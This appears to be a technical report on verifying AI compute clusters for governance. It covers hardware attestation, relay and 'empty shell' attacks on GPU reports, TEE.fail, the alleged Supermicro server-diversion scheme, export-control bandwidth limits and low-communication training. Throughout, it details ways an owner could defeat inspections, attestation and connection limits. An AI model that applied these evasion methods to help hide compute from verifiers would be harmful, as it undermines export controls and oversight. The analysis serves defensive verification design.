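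As with NVLink, management software decides which connections the adapters can use. In InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, administrators divide a cluster with partition keys. A partition key is a short number in each packet that identifies a group, and it does not encrypt anything. Another control admits devices by their identifiers. NVIDIA says its software can apply these settings across tens of thousands of GPUs in minutes instead of hours or days. The same software would let an owner merge two separate groups just as quickly. To a verifier, the settings are the owner's claims, like an unsigned inventory from the BMC.

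Adapters have the keys they would need to authenticate each other across the network and sign a statement about the exchange. This would show that a path between them existed at that moment, though the path could pass through any number of switches. Proving that an adapter has no other peers would also require signed evidence from the network switches, including their routing settings.

An adapter from another manufacturer might provide as much evidence as NVIDIA's, or none. It would have to meet the same conditions as the Broadcom and Astera chips discussed earlier. If the adapter lacks an SPDM responder, the verifier sees only a manufacturer and model number, which the adapter reports over PCIe without a signature. An agreement could require adapters that attest, but this would cover only declared adapters.

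### Cables, optical modules and the backplane

Neither of NVIDIA's lists of attesters includes the cables and optical modules that physically make the connections. A passive copper cable has no processor, though many contain a small memory chip with a model and serial number. An optical module, which converts electrical signals to light for a fibre, usually has a microcontroller as well. The adapter or switch reads this identity data over a slow management connection, and an owner may be able to rewrite it, as with the identity chips on accelerator cards. A manufacturer could build a key into an optical module to prove which module was in the port, but the key would not prove where the fibre went.

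The rack's copper backplane consists only of wires and connectors, so it can't hold a cryptographic key, but its fixed layout offers some protection. Each compute tray plugs into a set position, and an owner who wanted different NVLink connections would have to make or modify a part that carries hundreds of high-speed signals. Fibre between racks is much easier to rearrange. A technician can move a plug from one port to another in under a minute without changing the firmware evidence at either end.

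An inspector therefore has to verify this wiring. The inspector can start from the owner's cable plan, which large clusters need. The file format for NVIDIA's cable validation tool lists the machine and port at each end of every link, and has columns for the part numbers of the cable and optical modules. It covers InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink.

An inspector could trace a random sample of cables instead of every one. If one cable in a hundred differed from the plan, tracing 300 would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that differed. The inspector would need to choose the sample from ports on the actual machines, because undeclared cables wouldn't appear in the plan.

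## Why genuine parts do not prove the declared machine

An inspector who traces cables learns how a cluster's parts connect on the day of the visit. Between visits, the verifier has only the reports that the machines send. Valid reports from every part on the owner's list don't prove that the machine matches the list, because each report covers only the identity and firmware of a single part. The machine's composition, meaning which components it has, how many there are and how they connect, can change while every report stays valid.

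Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), a specification with contributors from Microsoft, Google and Intel, requires the platform to determine which devices are present. The platform can be the server, its BMC or an outside service in the same role. Devices aren't responsible for checking one another. For example, a PCIe bridge may relay messages from an attached drive without checking the drive itself. This works in a cloud company's own data centre, where the company runs the platform and wants an accurate list, but in a governed system the party under inspection runs the platform.

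### Omission, relay, double counting and substitution

The simplest way to exploit this is to leave a part out of the declaration. Nobody challenges an undeclared part, such as the fifth network adapter described earlier, so the owner doesn't have to break any cryptography or alter any firmware.

In a relay attack, the declared machine passes the verifier's challenge to a genuine part elsewhere and returns that part's answer. A fresh nonce does not prevent this, because the genuine part signs that nonce.

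Double counting means showing the same part at two inspections as if it were two parts. Suppose an owner declares 1,000 GPUs at each of two sites but has secretly sold half of them. The owner trucks the remaining 1,000 from one site to the other between visits. Inspectors who record only the model and firmware will count 2,000 GPUs. If they also record the public key in each GPU's certificate and compare their lists, they will find only 1,000 different keys. This check takes little effort, but it doesn't work for retimers, CPLDs or power supplies that have no keys of their own.

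The owner can also replace a part that has no key with one that behaves differently, and the evidence won't change because the original part never supplied any. The owner can copy the part's serial number and even a server's case, so they could substitute an entire machine if the inspector looks only at the outside.

### Eight valid reports and four possible machines

An owner declares one server with eight GPUs. The verifier sends a different nonce for each GPU through the BMC and receives eight reports. The signatures are valid, the eight certificates are different and lead back to NVIDIA, and the measurements match approved firmware.

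If nobody has extracted a GPU's keys, the verifier knows that at least eight genuine GPUs exist. Gu and colleagues describe a unique identity key that NVIDIA burns into each H100's fuses during manufacture, so one GPU cannot supply two of the eight identities. The verifier also knows that all eight GPUs had power and responded after it chose the nonces, and that each reported approved firmware.

The reports don't show how many other GPUs the owner has, where these eight are or whether any two of them can exchange data. The declared machine fits the reports, but so do at least three others:

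| Arrangement | GPUs in the declared server | GPUs elsewhere | Valid reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| As declared | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Hidden neighbour | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Split server | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Empty shell | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With a hidden neighbour, the declared server matches the owner's description except for a network adapter missing from the inventory, which connects it to a second server in the next rack. The owner can then train one model on sixteen GPUs across both servers. All the reports are true, but nobody challenges the eight GPUs in the second server.

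In the split server, the owner has moved four GPUs to a larger cluster in another building. The BMC, or a small computer placed in front of it, forwards four of the nonces to those GPUs and returns their answers with the rest.

The empty shell has no GPUs. A cheap computer at its network address forwards all eight challenges to a working server in another country. That server has eight GPUs connected in the declared way, so even a signed report of its topology would be accurate. NVIDIA's topology check for Hopper might expose the split server if the signed reports list each GPU's neighbours, but it would not expose the empty shell or the hidden neighbour, whose connection runs through a network adapter instead of NVLink.

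According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model for confidential mode covers some of this interference, including a host that detaches a GPU, assigns it to another virtual machine or physically removes it. Confidential mode is meant to keep the customer's data secret and intact when this happens, but a governance verifier needs to find out that the GPU has moved.

### The cuckoo attack

Bryan Parno described the relay problem, which he called the cuckoo attack, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008). In his example, a person wants to check that their computer is free of malware before trusting it with a secret. The computer has a TPM that can sign a record of the software that started. However, malware on the computer can forward the person's request to a TPM in a second machine, which the attacker owns and which runs clean software. The second TPM signs an accurate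 statement about its own machine, and the person mistakes it for a statement about theirs.

Checking the certificate more carefully doesn't help, because the attacker's TPM is genuine too. The person needs to know which TPM is inside the computer in front of them. One of Parno's remedies is a code on the outside of the computer that identifies the TPM's key. This works well if the attacker is far away and has never touched the case, but the owner of a governed system can print a new label.

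### TEE.fail and borrowed GPU reports

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which brought this kind of relay to AI servers. They first attacked the CPU, using a memory interposer built from cheap off-the-shelf electronics to extract attestation keys from machines with Intel's and AMD's latest protections, according to SC Media. Both companies use deterministic memory encryption, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, and someone who records enough ciphertext can infer some of the data. With a key extracted from an Intel processor, even another manufacturer's CPU can produce a report identifying it as a protected Intel machine, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

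The researchers found that NVIDIA's GPU reports are not tied to the protected virtual machine that presents them. Without extracting a key from the GPU, an attacker can run one genuine GPU in confidential mode and present its report in place of one from another GPU that has no protection. The weakness applies to the H100, H200, B100 and B200. The researchers say they could convince users that their chats with a language model were protected inside a GPU when the model was running unprotected.

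Both parts of the attack matter because NVIDIA's scheme depends on the CPU. Normally, approved software in the virtual machine checks the GPU's report and opens an encrypted session with the GPU, and an outsider relies on the CPU's report to confirm that this software is running. If an attacker can forge the CPU's report, the outsider no longer has reason to believe that the reported GPU is the one doing the work. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers describing the protected virtual machine as the trust anchor for the GPU.

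This could undermine an agreement that requires GPUs to run an approved monitoring program. The owner could keep some GPUs in confidential mode to answer challenges and do the real work on others. A verifier who compares keys makes this expensive, because every GPU on the declared list must then exist and be available to answer. The owner needs eight spare GPUs to hide the work of eight others. Without that comparison, one GPU could supply any number of reports.

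Intel (2025) responded to TEE.fail that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, and, like AMD, it planned no mitigation. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have released a fix for the missing link between the GPU's report and the virtual machine. In the 2026 talk described in the previous section, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson still treated binding components together as an open challenge.

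### Session keys that bind a GPU to one host

The CPU and GPU could each sign a description of the SPDM session from which the virtual machine and the GPU derive their encryption keys. Let T be a hash of the messages that opened this session. The two reports would then be:

GPU report = Sign(GPU key, nonce ‖ T ‖ GPU measurements)

CPU report = Sign(CPU key, nonce ‖ T ‖ virtual machine measurements)

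The verifier accepts the CPU and GPU reports only if both contain the same session hash, T. A report from another GPU would contain the hash of a different session, so the verifier would reject it. For eight GPUs, the CPU's report would cover eight such hashes.

This would be a real improvement, and most of what it needs already exists, since SPDM has the device sign the opening messages of a session. But it works only if the CPU's attestation key is secret, and TEE.fail extracted that key. The approved software must also not pass the session keys to anyone else. If both conditions hold, the split server becomes much harder to maintain, because one virtual machine must have a working session with all eight GPUs during the check.

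The owner could still forward the session's messages over a network, since a session doesn't limit distance. The empty shell also remains possible, because the distant server contains both the virtual machine and the GPUs. A hidden neighbour is unaffected too.

### A parts list signed at the factory

The Trusted Computing Group, which developed DICE, also defines a platform certificate, a list of components that the server's manufacturer signs and links to the server's TPM. The list includes details such as model and serial number. A buyer can compare the delivered machine with the list to check whether anyone swapped parts in transit.

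The list is useful to a governance verifier mainly because it doesn't come from the owner. If it includes the eight GPUs' identities, the owner can't fill gaps in the declared server with GPUs from another one. But a GPU still matches its entry after it leaves the server, so the certificate alone would not reveal the split server or the empty shell.

The certificates could also help reveal undeclared servers if the verifier had the manufacturer's records of how many it had issued. The Open Compute Project includes an audit of the number of signed certificates among its controls for the keys that certify devices. If a manufacturer had certified 10,000 servers for one owner and the owner declared only 9,000, the verifier would know to ask about the other 1,000. This would help find undeclared servers bought through normal channels, but not those the owner bought through a front company or assembled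 from spare parts.

All of this assumes an honest manufacturer and a reliable way to read the components' identities years later. For a part without a key, the comparison still relies on a serial number that the owner can copy. The TPM has to stay on its original board, or the owner can use it to give another server the same identity. Repairs also require signed updates to the component list. If a 10,000-GPU cluster replaced one per cent of its GPUs each month, the manufacturer or another trusted party would have to sign for all 100 replacements. Otherwise the list would soon be out of date, and the verifier would have to accept the owner's explanation for each mismatch.

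### Challenges at the same moment

A verifier can challenge every site within the same few minutes, which leaves no time to truck equipment between sites. This is more useful for parts without keys than for GPUs, because comparing GPU keys already prevents double counting. For parts without keys, it works only if an inspector is at every site to look at them.

The challenge could also require each GPU to fill its memory with data calculated from the nonce and return a result that depends on all of it. A GPU in the middle of a hidden training run would have to stop to answer. If 10,000 GPUs took five minutes each, the owner would lose about 833 GPU-hours per check, which seems bearable once a month but not once an hour. The method works only on GPUs the verifier knows about, and only if they can't get the answer from another machine.

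### How far away can the answer come from?

A relay takes time because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. A GPU 100 kilometres away adds at least one millisecond to the round trip, and one 5,000 kilometres away adds at least 50. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply limits how far away the GPU can be.

The accuracy of a timing test depends on how predictable the GPU's response time is. Alves and colleagues timed an SPDM start-up at around 66 milliseconds. If signing times vary by one millisecond, a verifier who tolerates this variation cannot rule out a relay to a GPU 100 kilometres away. The test could expose an empty shell that relies on a server on another continent, but it would miss a split between two neighbouring buildings. To confine a GPU to within 100 metres, the verifier would need to detect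 a difference of one microsecond.

Cryptographers have designed distance-bounding protocols for this purpose. The device answers a rapid series of one-bit questions and signs the whole exchange afterwards, so the slow signature doesn't affect the timing. A GPU would need a dedicated circuit to answer quickly enough, and manufacturers don't advertise one on current server GPUs. The clock must also be close to the GPU and outside the owner's control, which means installing the verifier's own device in the owner's building. Even then, the result depends on the key staying inside the GPU, because an owner who had extracted it could put a copy next to the clock.

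### Dummy servers in a warehouse

A US prosecution suggests how an owner could prepare for a site visit, the obvious way to find an empty shell. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China without the required licences: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The indictment doesn't name Supermicro, but the company has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

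The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. To deceive Supermicro's compliance team, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer claimed to store the real servers. Some allegedly stood in a warehouse for a company audit in August 2025.

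Prosecutors say the defendants reused some of these dummies for a US Department of Commerce inspection in December 2025. Ting-Wei Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The indictment also alleges that the defendants arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases, which suggested that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

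Only part of this has been admitted in court. The Indian Express reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. His plea is not a finding against the other two. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and describes itself as a victim. An investigation led by its independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme.

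Reviewing paperwork may not have been enough either. Gerut reports that an earlier internal investigation in 2024 examined eleven export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. The court records suggest the alleged scheme was already under way by then.

If the allegations are true, the inspectors relied on the shape of a case and the number on a sticker, which anyone could copy. They could have caught the deception by switching on a server they chose and sending its GPUs a fresh challenge, which a non-working replica cannot answer. The inspector should connect a computer directly to the server, disconnect every other cable and check for radio links, so that nothing can relay the challenge to a real machine, and then compare the GPU certificates with the manufacturer's sales records.

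The inspector wouldn't need to test every server in the warehouse. If half the servers were dummies, five random tests would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. If one in ten were a dummy, 29 tests would have about a 95 per cent chance. A server with eight GPUs can draw around ten kilowatts, which may be more than an ordinary warehouse socket supplies, but the inspector needs to power only one at a time.

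The inspector has to be next to the machine when it responds to a challenge, because a remote challenge alone could have failed to detect the dummies in the warehouse. The diverted servers presumably contained genuine GPUs with approved firmware, and those GPUs could have responded in place of the dummies if their new operators had cooperated.

Electricity would have been another useful check. If each server cost $400,000 and drew ten kilowatts, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers, which would need more than 60 megawatts. The buyer would have had to show a power supply of that size or, if it claimed to be storing the servers, explain why such expensive machines were idle.

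Space and power are also at issue in a separate case in Taiwan, where prosecutors charged eight people in August 2026 over the resale of Supermicro servers. UDN's court report *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* says that Supermicro and NVIDIA sent staff to inspect the buyer's data-centre space in September 2025. Prosecutors allege that the buyer passed off a price quotation as a lease, and that an NVIDIA manager in Taiwan concealed that the space couldn't support the 130 servers on order. An accused project manager at the data-centre company denies wrongdoing. The sale went ahead despite the inspection, and prosecutors say the scheme unravelled later, when one of the accused submitted false documents for a licence to export the last 56 servers.

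## Whether a limit on connections limits the cluster

An owner can hide a second server behind a declared one because nothing in the declared server blocks the connection. Some export-control and governance proposals would make the chips block it. If a GPU could exchange data quickly only with a small, known group, the verifier would worry less about undeclared GPUs, because the owner couldn't easily use them all to train one large model.

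This argument depends on two claims: that training a large model needs fast links between many chips, and that the hardware can enforce a limit on those links. If either is false, the limit does not keep the cluster small.

### The 600 GB/s threshold

The United States put a limit of this kind into its export rules in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two thresholds. The first was for computing power, and a chip that could do 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second met it. The second was a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s), counting both directions and every connection except those to memory.

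NVIDIA's A100 passed both tests. NVIDIA then made the A800 for China, with NVLink cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and later the H800, a version of the H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. The H800's PCIe connection adds about 128 GB/s, counting both directions, for a total of 528 GB/s. Both chips kept the computing power that matters most for AI.

The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the higher rate, so a setting the buyer could reverse would not have exempted a chip. NVIDIA said nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. But under the rule, a chip's transfer rate was the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so an exporter could classify the chip without anyone measuring it.

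The slower links did not keep clusters small. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training V3, a model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers arranged the work so that much of the communication happened while the chips were computing.

By then, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had replaced the threshold with tests of processing performance and performance density, which is processing performance divided by chip area. The agency had learned that chips outside the 2022 rule could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to replace restricted ones. In one reply to public comments, the agency says the transfer rate remains part of the test, but the new rule's text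 doesn't include it, and the law firm Baker McKenzie and the National Law Review both describe it as removed. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had much less computing power than the H100 but the same 900 GB/s NVLink.

### Selling chips in fixed sets

In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also asked for designs that would make a powerful chip unsuitable for training the largest models, so that it could exempt the chip from the controls. Such designs could bring back limits on connections in another form. The Bureau's example was a product containing up to 256 AI accelerators, along with their CPUs and network adapters. The chips would communicate at high speed inside the product, but at no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside it, in at least one direction. Each device might prove that it belonged to the product by signing with a private key held in a tamperproof root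 of trust on its own silicon.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed the fixed-set proposal in a 2024 report, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. It would let chips communicate at high speed only with a group chosen in advance. The 600 GB/s threshold had slowed every link of a chip equally and put no limit on how many chips an owner could connect, whereas a fixed set restricts only links to chips outside the group.

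The idea is still discussed. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, lists fixed sets and "bandwidth bottlenecking" among the ways to prevent unauthorised training. It warns that some of its mechanisms may need years of research before they are secure, and suggests a staged delay before companies have to comply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers hardware checks for similar purposes, including reports of a chip's location. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts twenty proposed mechanisms by function and finds that engineers have largely not examined such proposals. No manufacturer appears to sell a fixed set yet.

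### Where the limit is enforced

A simple limit is strongest when it is set in fuses. During manufacture, a chipmaker can blow fuses that permanently disable some of a GPU's link circuits, and no driver, BMC or CPLD can re-enable them. Fuses are less convenient for a fixed set, because the members have to recognise one another and failed parts have to be replaced. If one per cent of the GPUs in a set of 256 needed replacing each month, the manufacturer would have to admit two or three new members each time. The membership therefore has to be editable, and whoever holds the key that authorises changes can enlarge the set.

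Firmware can handle changes in cluster membership. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare places where an AI accelerator could enforce many kinds of rules. They consider firmware harder to circumvent than ordinary software if the device runs only signed releases and refuses older ones. Refusing older releases matters here because a manufacturer that adds a link limit in an update will already have signed releases without it.

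They also describe a physical attack on signed firmware. The attacker disturbs the supply voltage while the chip checks the signature, and an unprotected chip may then accept altered firmware. A link limit in GPU firmware could therefore depend on the voltage regulator, which has no cryptographic key and often accepts commands from any chip on its bus. The GPU's evidence might not reveal the change if the altered firmware also controlled the measurements.

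A driver offers much weaker protection because it runs on the owner's CPU. NVIDIA did not support direct transfers between GPUs on its GeForce RTX 4090, a consumer card, so data had to pass through main memory. In 2024 the company tiny corp published a modified version of NVIDIA's open-source driver that enabled these transfers over PCIe. The hardware could already do them, and nobody had to replace a chip or forge a firmware signature. Once the driver was public, other owners could use it too.

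That restriction separated a cheap product from an expensive one, and NVIDIA may not have tried hard to protect it. Still, an agreement that relied on a driver would have the same weakness. A protected virtual machine could prove that it ran the approved driver, but Petrie and Aarne point out that this proof doesn't prevent the owner from running other software at another time.

An NVLink switch could enforce the limit by refusing to connect GPUs in different groups. In current systems the owner's management software sets these groups, and the signed evidence doesn't appear to cover them. A network adapter is also well placed to enforce the limit, because traffic to other servers passes through it and it already has encryption hardware. But Petrie and Aarne note that a buyer can swap the adapter for another manufacturer's, as Amazon does in its NVL72 racks. Being able to swap it helps a third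 party add a limit to existing servers, but also helps an owner remove one.

The table compares these places.

| Where the limit is | What could undo it | Part that deserves most suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| GPU fuses | Altering the silicon, or using a port the fuses don't cover | Adapter on an uncovered port |
| GPU firmware | An older signed release, or an attack on the signature check | Voltage regulator, or any controller that can reset the GPU |
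| Driver | Installing another driver | None needed |
| NVLink switch | Changing the partitions | Management software |
| Network adapter | Replacing or adding an adapter | PCIe switch, which connects the new adapter to the GPUs |

The table omits the management card that carries the BMC because data between GPUs doesn't pass through it. The card could report on a limit, but Petrie and Aarne warn that its readings may be easier to falsify than those of a part on the main data path.

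New protection would also take years to reach most of the relevant chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding hardware of this kind to the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. During that time, an owner could do the restricted work on GPUs made without the limit.

### Routes that the limit leaves open

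A limit on one of a GPU's ports doesn't necessarily affect the others. If the limit covers only NVLink, the GPU can still exchange 64 GB/s in each direction over a sixteen-lane PCIe 5.0 connection. The 2022 rule avoided this by counting all the ports together. A fixed set would have to do the same and include any debugging or management connection fast enough to matter.

The owner could also try to bypass the limit by adding an adapter. Suppose the set's declared adapters enforce the 1 GB/s limit correctly, but the added one doesn't. If the GPU requires a signature from every device it exchanges data with, it would reject the new adapter however the PCIe switch between them is configured. The switch's configuration matters only if the GPU relies on the declared adapters to enforce the limit, because it would then accept the new one.

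The path through the CPU is harder to close. The CPU belongs to the set, so the GPU will send it data at full speed, and software on the CPU can pass that data to an adapter, a drive or another computer. A GPU can verify that the CPU is a member, but it cannot track where the data goes next. A sound design would also restrict the CPU's own connections, or encrypt the GPUs' traffic so that the CPU receives only what an approved program releases.

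Signatures at start-up would not be enough on any of these routes, because an owner could insert an interposer afterwards. Every message needs authentication, as in PCIe IDE or an SPDM session. Petrie and Aarne include confidential, authenticated communication between devices in their design requirements, but the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions only signatures.

Even with these weaknesses, a working fixed set has an advantage over an inventory. The verifier doesn't have to find an undeclared adapter, because the GPU won't use it. There may still be a hidden server in the next rack, but its link to the declared one is slow. The effect of the slow link depends on how much data training has to send.

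### How much data a training step sends

In ordinary data-parallel training of a model with 7 billion parameters, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. At the end of a step, every GPU has a gradient, which is a list of 7 billion numbers, one suggested change per parameter. The GPUs average their gradients before any of them starts the next step.

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the gradient takes up 14 gigabytes. GPUs often average their gradients in two passes around a ring. In the first, they add up shares of the gradient until each GPU holds the finished total for one share. In the second, they pass the finished shares around. With N GPUs, each one sends:

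data per step = 2 × (N − 1)/N × 14 GB

For a large N, this is close to 28 gigabytes. The table shows how long the transfer takes at several one-way speeds, and the average time per step if the GPUs synchronise only once every 500 steps.

| Link | Speed | Synchronising every step | Average, once in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 NVLink | 450 GB/s | 0.06 s | 0.1 ms |
| H800 NVLink | 200 GB/s | 0.14 s | 0.3 ms |
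| PCIe 5.0, sixteen lanes | 64 GB/s | 0.44 s | 0.9 ms |
| One 400-gigabit network adapter | 50 GB/s | 0.56 s | 1.1 ms |
| Proposed limit for a fixed set | 1 GB/s | 28 s | 56 ms |

These figures assume that links run at their full rated speed, that messages start without delay and that GPUs don't compute while they communicate. They also assume that each GPU sends all its data over the link in question. In a real cluster, the eight GPUs in a server usually combine their gradients over NVLink first, so each of the eight adapters carries about an eighth of the total and needs roughly 0.07 seconds instead of 0.56. For the last row, the members of each set combine their gradients, then the set exchanges one copy with the other sets.

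Half a second of communication matters less when each step involves more computing. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. If a GPU processes 16,384 tokens per step and achieves 400 trillion operations a second, the computing takes about 1.7 seconds. Adding 0.56 seconds for communication makes the step 28 per cent longer than it would be with 450 GB/s links, a significant but tolerable slowdown. At 1 GB/s the step takes about seventeen times as long as the computing alone, and the owner would do better to train on a single set.

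The H800's limit added only a fraction of a second to each step of ordinary training, but the proposed boundary around a fixed set would be close to prohibitive because of the figures in the table's last column.

### Training that rarely synchronises

Researchers developed low-communication training mainly to use computers in different places. It reduces traffic by making the GPUs synchronise less often. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a widely used version in *DiLoCo* (2023). Several groups of GPUs start with the same model. Each group trains its own copy for about 500 steps without contacting the others, then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The groups average these changes, apply the result to the shared model and start again. The average has one number per parameter, as a gradient does, so each exchange is about the same size as in ordinary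 training.

Douillard and colleagues tested language models of up to 400 million parameters. Models trained across eight groups did about as well as conventionally trained ones, although the groups communicated 500 times less. These models were small even for 2023, so the result alone didn't show that frontier training could get around a limit on connections.

Later work used larger models. In *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), Douillard and other colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with similar quality. The groups kept computing while they exchanged one part of the model at a time, and they compressed each number they sent to four bits. In *Scaling Laws for DiLoCo* (2025), Zachary Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 10 billion parameters. Dividing the work among more groups made the models' predictions somewhat worse, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

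The company Prime Intellect showed in late 2024 that the approach works outside a laboratory's own network. It trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using up to fourteen eight-GPU servers at a time across three continents. There was no matching conventional run for comparison, so the project is better evidence that such training is practical than of whether it reduces quality.

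For a fixed set that exchanges data once every 500 steps, the 1 GB/s limit adds 56 milliseconds to a step of 1.7 seconds, or about 3 per cent. This share stays about the same for a larger model, because the computing and the data to exchange both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters on sets of 256 GPUs, each exchange would take about 27 minutes, but the 500 steps between exchanges would take more than 13 hours.

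### What the slow boundary still prevents

A defender of fixed sets can answer that low-communication training works only if each set can hold the whole model. With common settings, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A set of eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes each has 640 gigabytes, enough for at most 40 billion parameters. The practical limit is lower because the GPUs also store intermediate results. To train a larger model, the owner would have to spread a single copy across several sets.

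That requires much more frequent traffic. If one set calculates the first half of a model and another set calculates the second half, the first set has to send its intermediate result across the boundary for every token. In a large model, this could be 16,384 numbers of two bytes each. A step with 4 million tokens would then send 131 gigabytes forward and the same amount back, which takes more than two minutes in each direction at 1 GB/s. The owner can compress this data too, but cannot wait 500 steps to send it.

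The size of the set therefore matters more than one would expect from the 1 GB/s figure. By the same calculation, 256 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, the upper end of the agency's example, could hold a model of more than a trillion parameters, so a limit that high would restrict model size very little. A limit of eight GPUs would be much tighter, although newer GPUs have several times the 80 gigabytes of memory assumed here.

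Small sets also force the owner to use more groups. Ten thousand GPUs make up about 40 sets of 256 but 1,250 sets of eight. The published experiments mostly used a handful of groups, and the results from Charles and colleagues suggest that quality falls as the number rises. An owner might avoid some of that loss with larger models, more training data or better methods. But nobody seems to have shown that 1,250 groups can train a frontier model efficiently, and INTELLECT-1 was less than a sixtieth of the size of DeepSeek-V3. Slow links probably still hinder training significantly at that scale, but it would be risky to assume that they always will, since better algorithms can reduce the effect after the chips have been sold.

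Defenders of the limit can also argue that a large cluster would be detectable. Ten thousand GPUs fill 1,250 servers, which draw about 12.5 megawatts at ten kilowatts each, whatever training method the owner uses. In the example with 7 billion parameters, each set would also send a 28-second burst of traffic about every 15 minutes, which a trusted meter could detect even if the data were encrypted. *Streaming DiLoCo* makes the bursts harder to detect because it spreads the exchange over time, and an owner could hide the remaining traffic among backups or customer requests.

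A tighter limit would be harder to evade than a search for patterns. The 28 gigabytes, spread over 500 steps, average 33 megabytes a second, so the proposed 1 GB/s is about thirty times what low-communication training needs. At 3 megabytes a second, each exchange would take more than two and a half hours instead of 28 seconds. Compressing the numbers to four bits would cut the exchange to 39 minutes, still almost three times as long as the 500 steps of computing.

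The owner could still serve a chatbot under such a limit. A set that produced 500,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, would send only 2 megabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's example allows the limit to apply in one direction, so the owner could still load new models quickly if only outgoing data were slow. Video services and backups to outside storage would suffer most. A limit this tight would make any route it missed more useful to the owner, since one unrestricted network adapter at 50 GB/s could carry more than 16,000 times as much data as the permitted connection.

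## Which components a governance scheme must trust

How much a part matters depends on what the owner has promised. If the owner has promised to limit a cluster's size, an undeclared network adapter can let the cluster exceed that limit, while an altered fan controller in the same server may make no difference. The trusted set for a promise is every part whose misbehaviour could make a false claim pass the verifier's checks. A part belongs to this set because the checks depend on it, even if it doesn't deserve trust.

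### Four kinds of misbehaviour

Forging means supplying a false statement that the verifier accepts, as in BadRAM, where memory modules reported twice their real size. Suppressing means withholding a true statement, for example when a BMC leaves an adapter out of its inventory. Observing means copying data or keys without changing anything, and denying service means stopping the machine or the check.

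A governance scheme must trust any part that can forge evidence. Suppressing evidence works only if the verifier doesn't detect that it is missing. A fixed list of expected replies prevents this for declared parts, but not for undeclared ones. A switch that copies training data harms the owner but doesn't help a false claim pass, unless the data include a key that signs evidence. A part that can only stop the server can't produce a pass if the verifier treats a missing reply as a failure. A scheme can therefore avoid having to trust many parts by changing its rules, without changing hardware.

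### Five promises and ten parts

An owner might promise that a chip is in a certain place, that the owner still has a certain number of chips, that a chip stops working without a licence, that a particular workload ran, or that a cluster stays below a certain size. The table shows which components each promise depends on. It assumes that the verifier has a list of the GPUs' public keys, chooses the nonces and fails any machine that doesn't answer, and that traffic between chips is unencrypted. "Perhaps" marks a component that matters only on some boards or if a further attack succeeds.

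| Part | Location | Number of chips | Licence | Workload | Cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Yes: signs the reply | Yes: holds the key that the verifier counts | Yes: checks the licence | Yes: does the computing | Yes: exchanges data with other GPUs |
| CPU and its software | No: can only delay or drop the reply | No: cannot sign for a GPU | No: can only block the licence | Yes: runs the approved program | Yes: can pass data to other machines |
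| BMC | No: can only delay or drop the reply | No: a repeated key exposes a reused reply | Perhaps: could install older GPU firmware | Perhaps: could change firmware between checks | Yes: compiles the inventory |
| NVLink switch and its software | No: not on the reply's path | No: cannot sign for a GPU | No: not on the licence's path | Yes: can alter results | Yes: decides which GPUs connect |
| Network adapter | No: can only delay or drop the reply | No: cannot sign for a GPU | No: can only block the licence | Yes: can alter results from other servers | Yes: connects servers |
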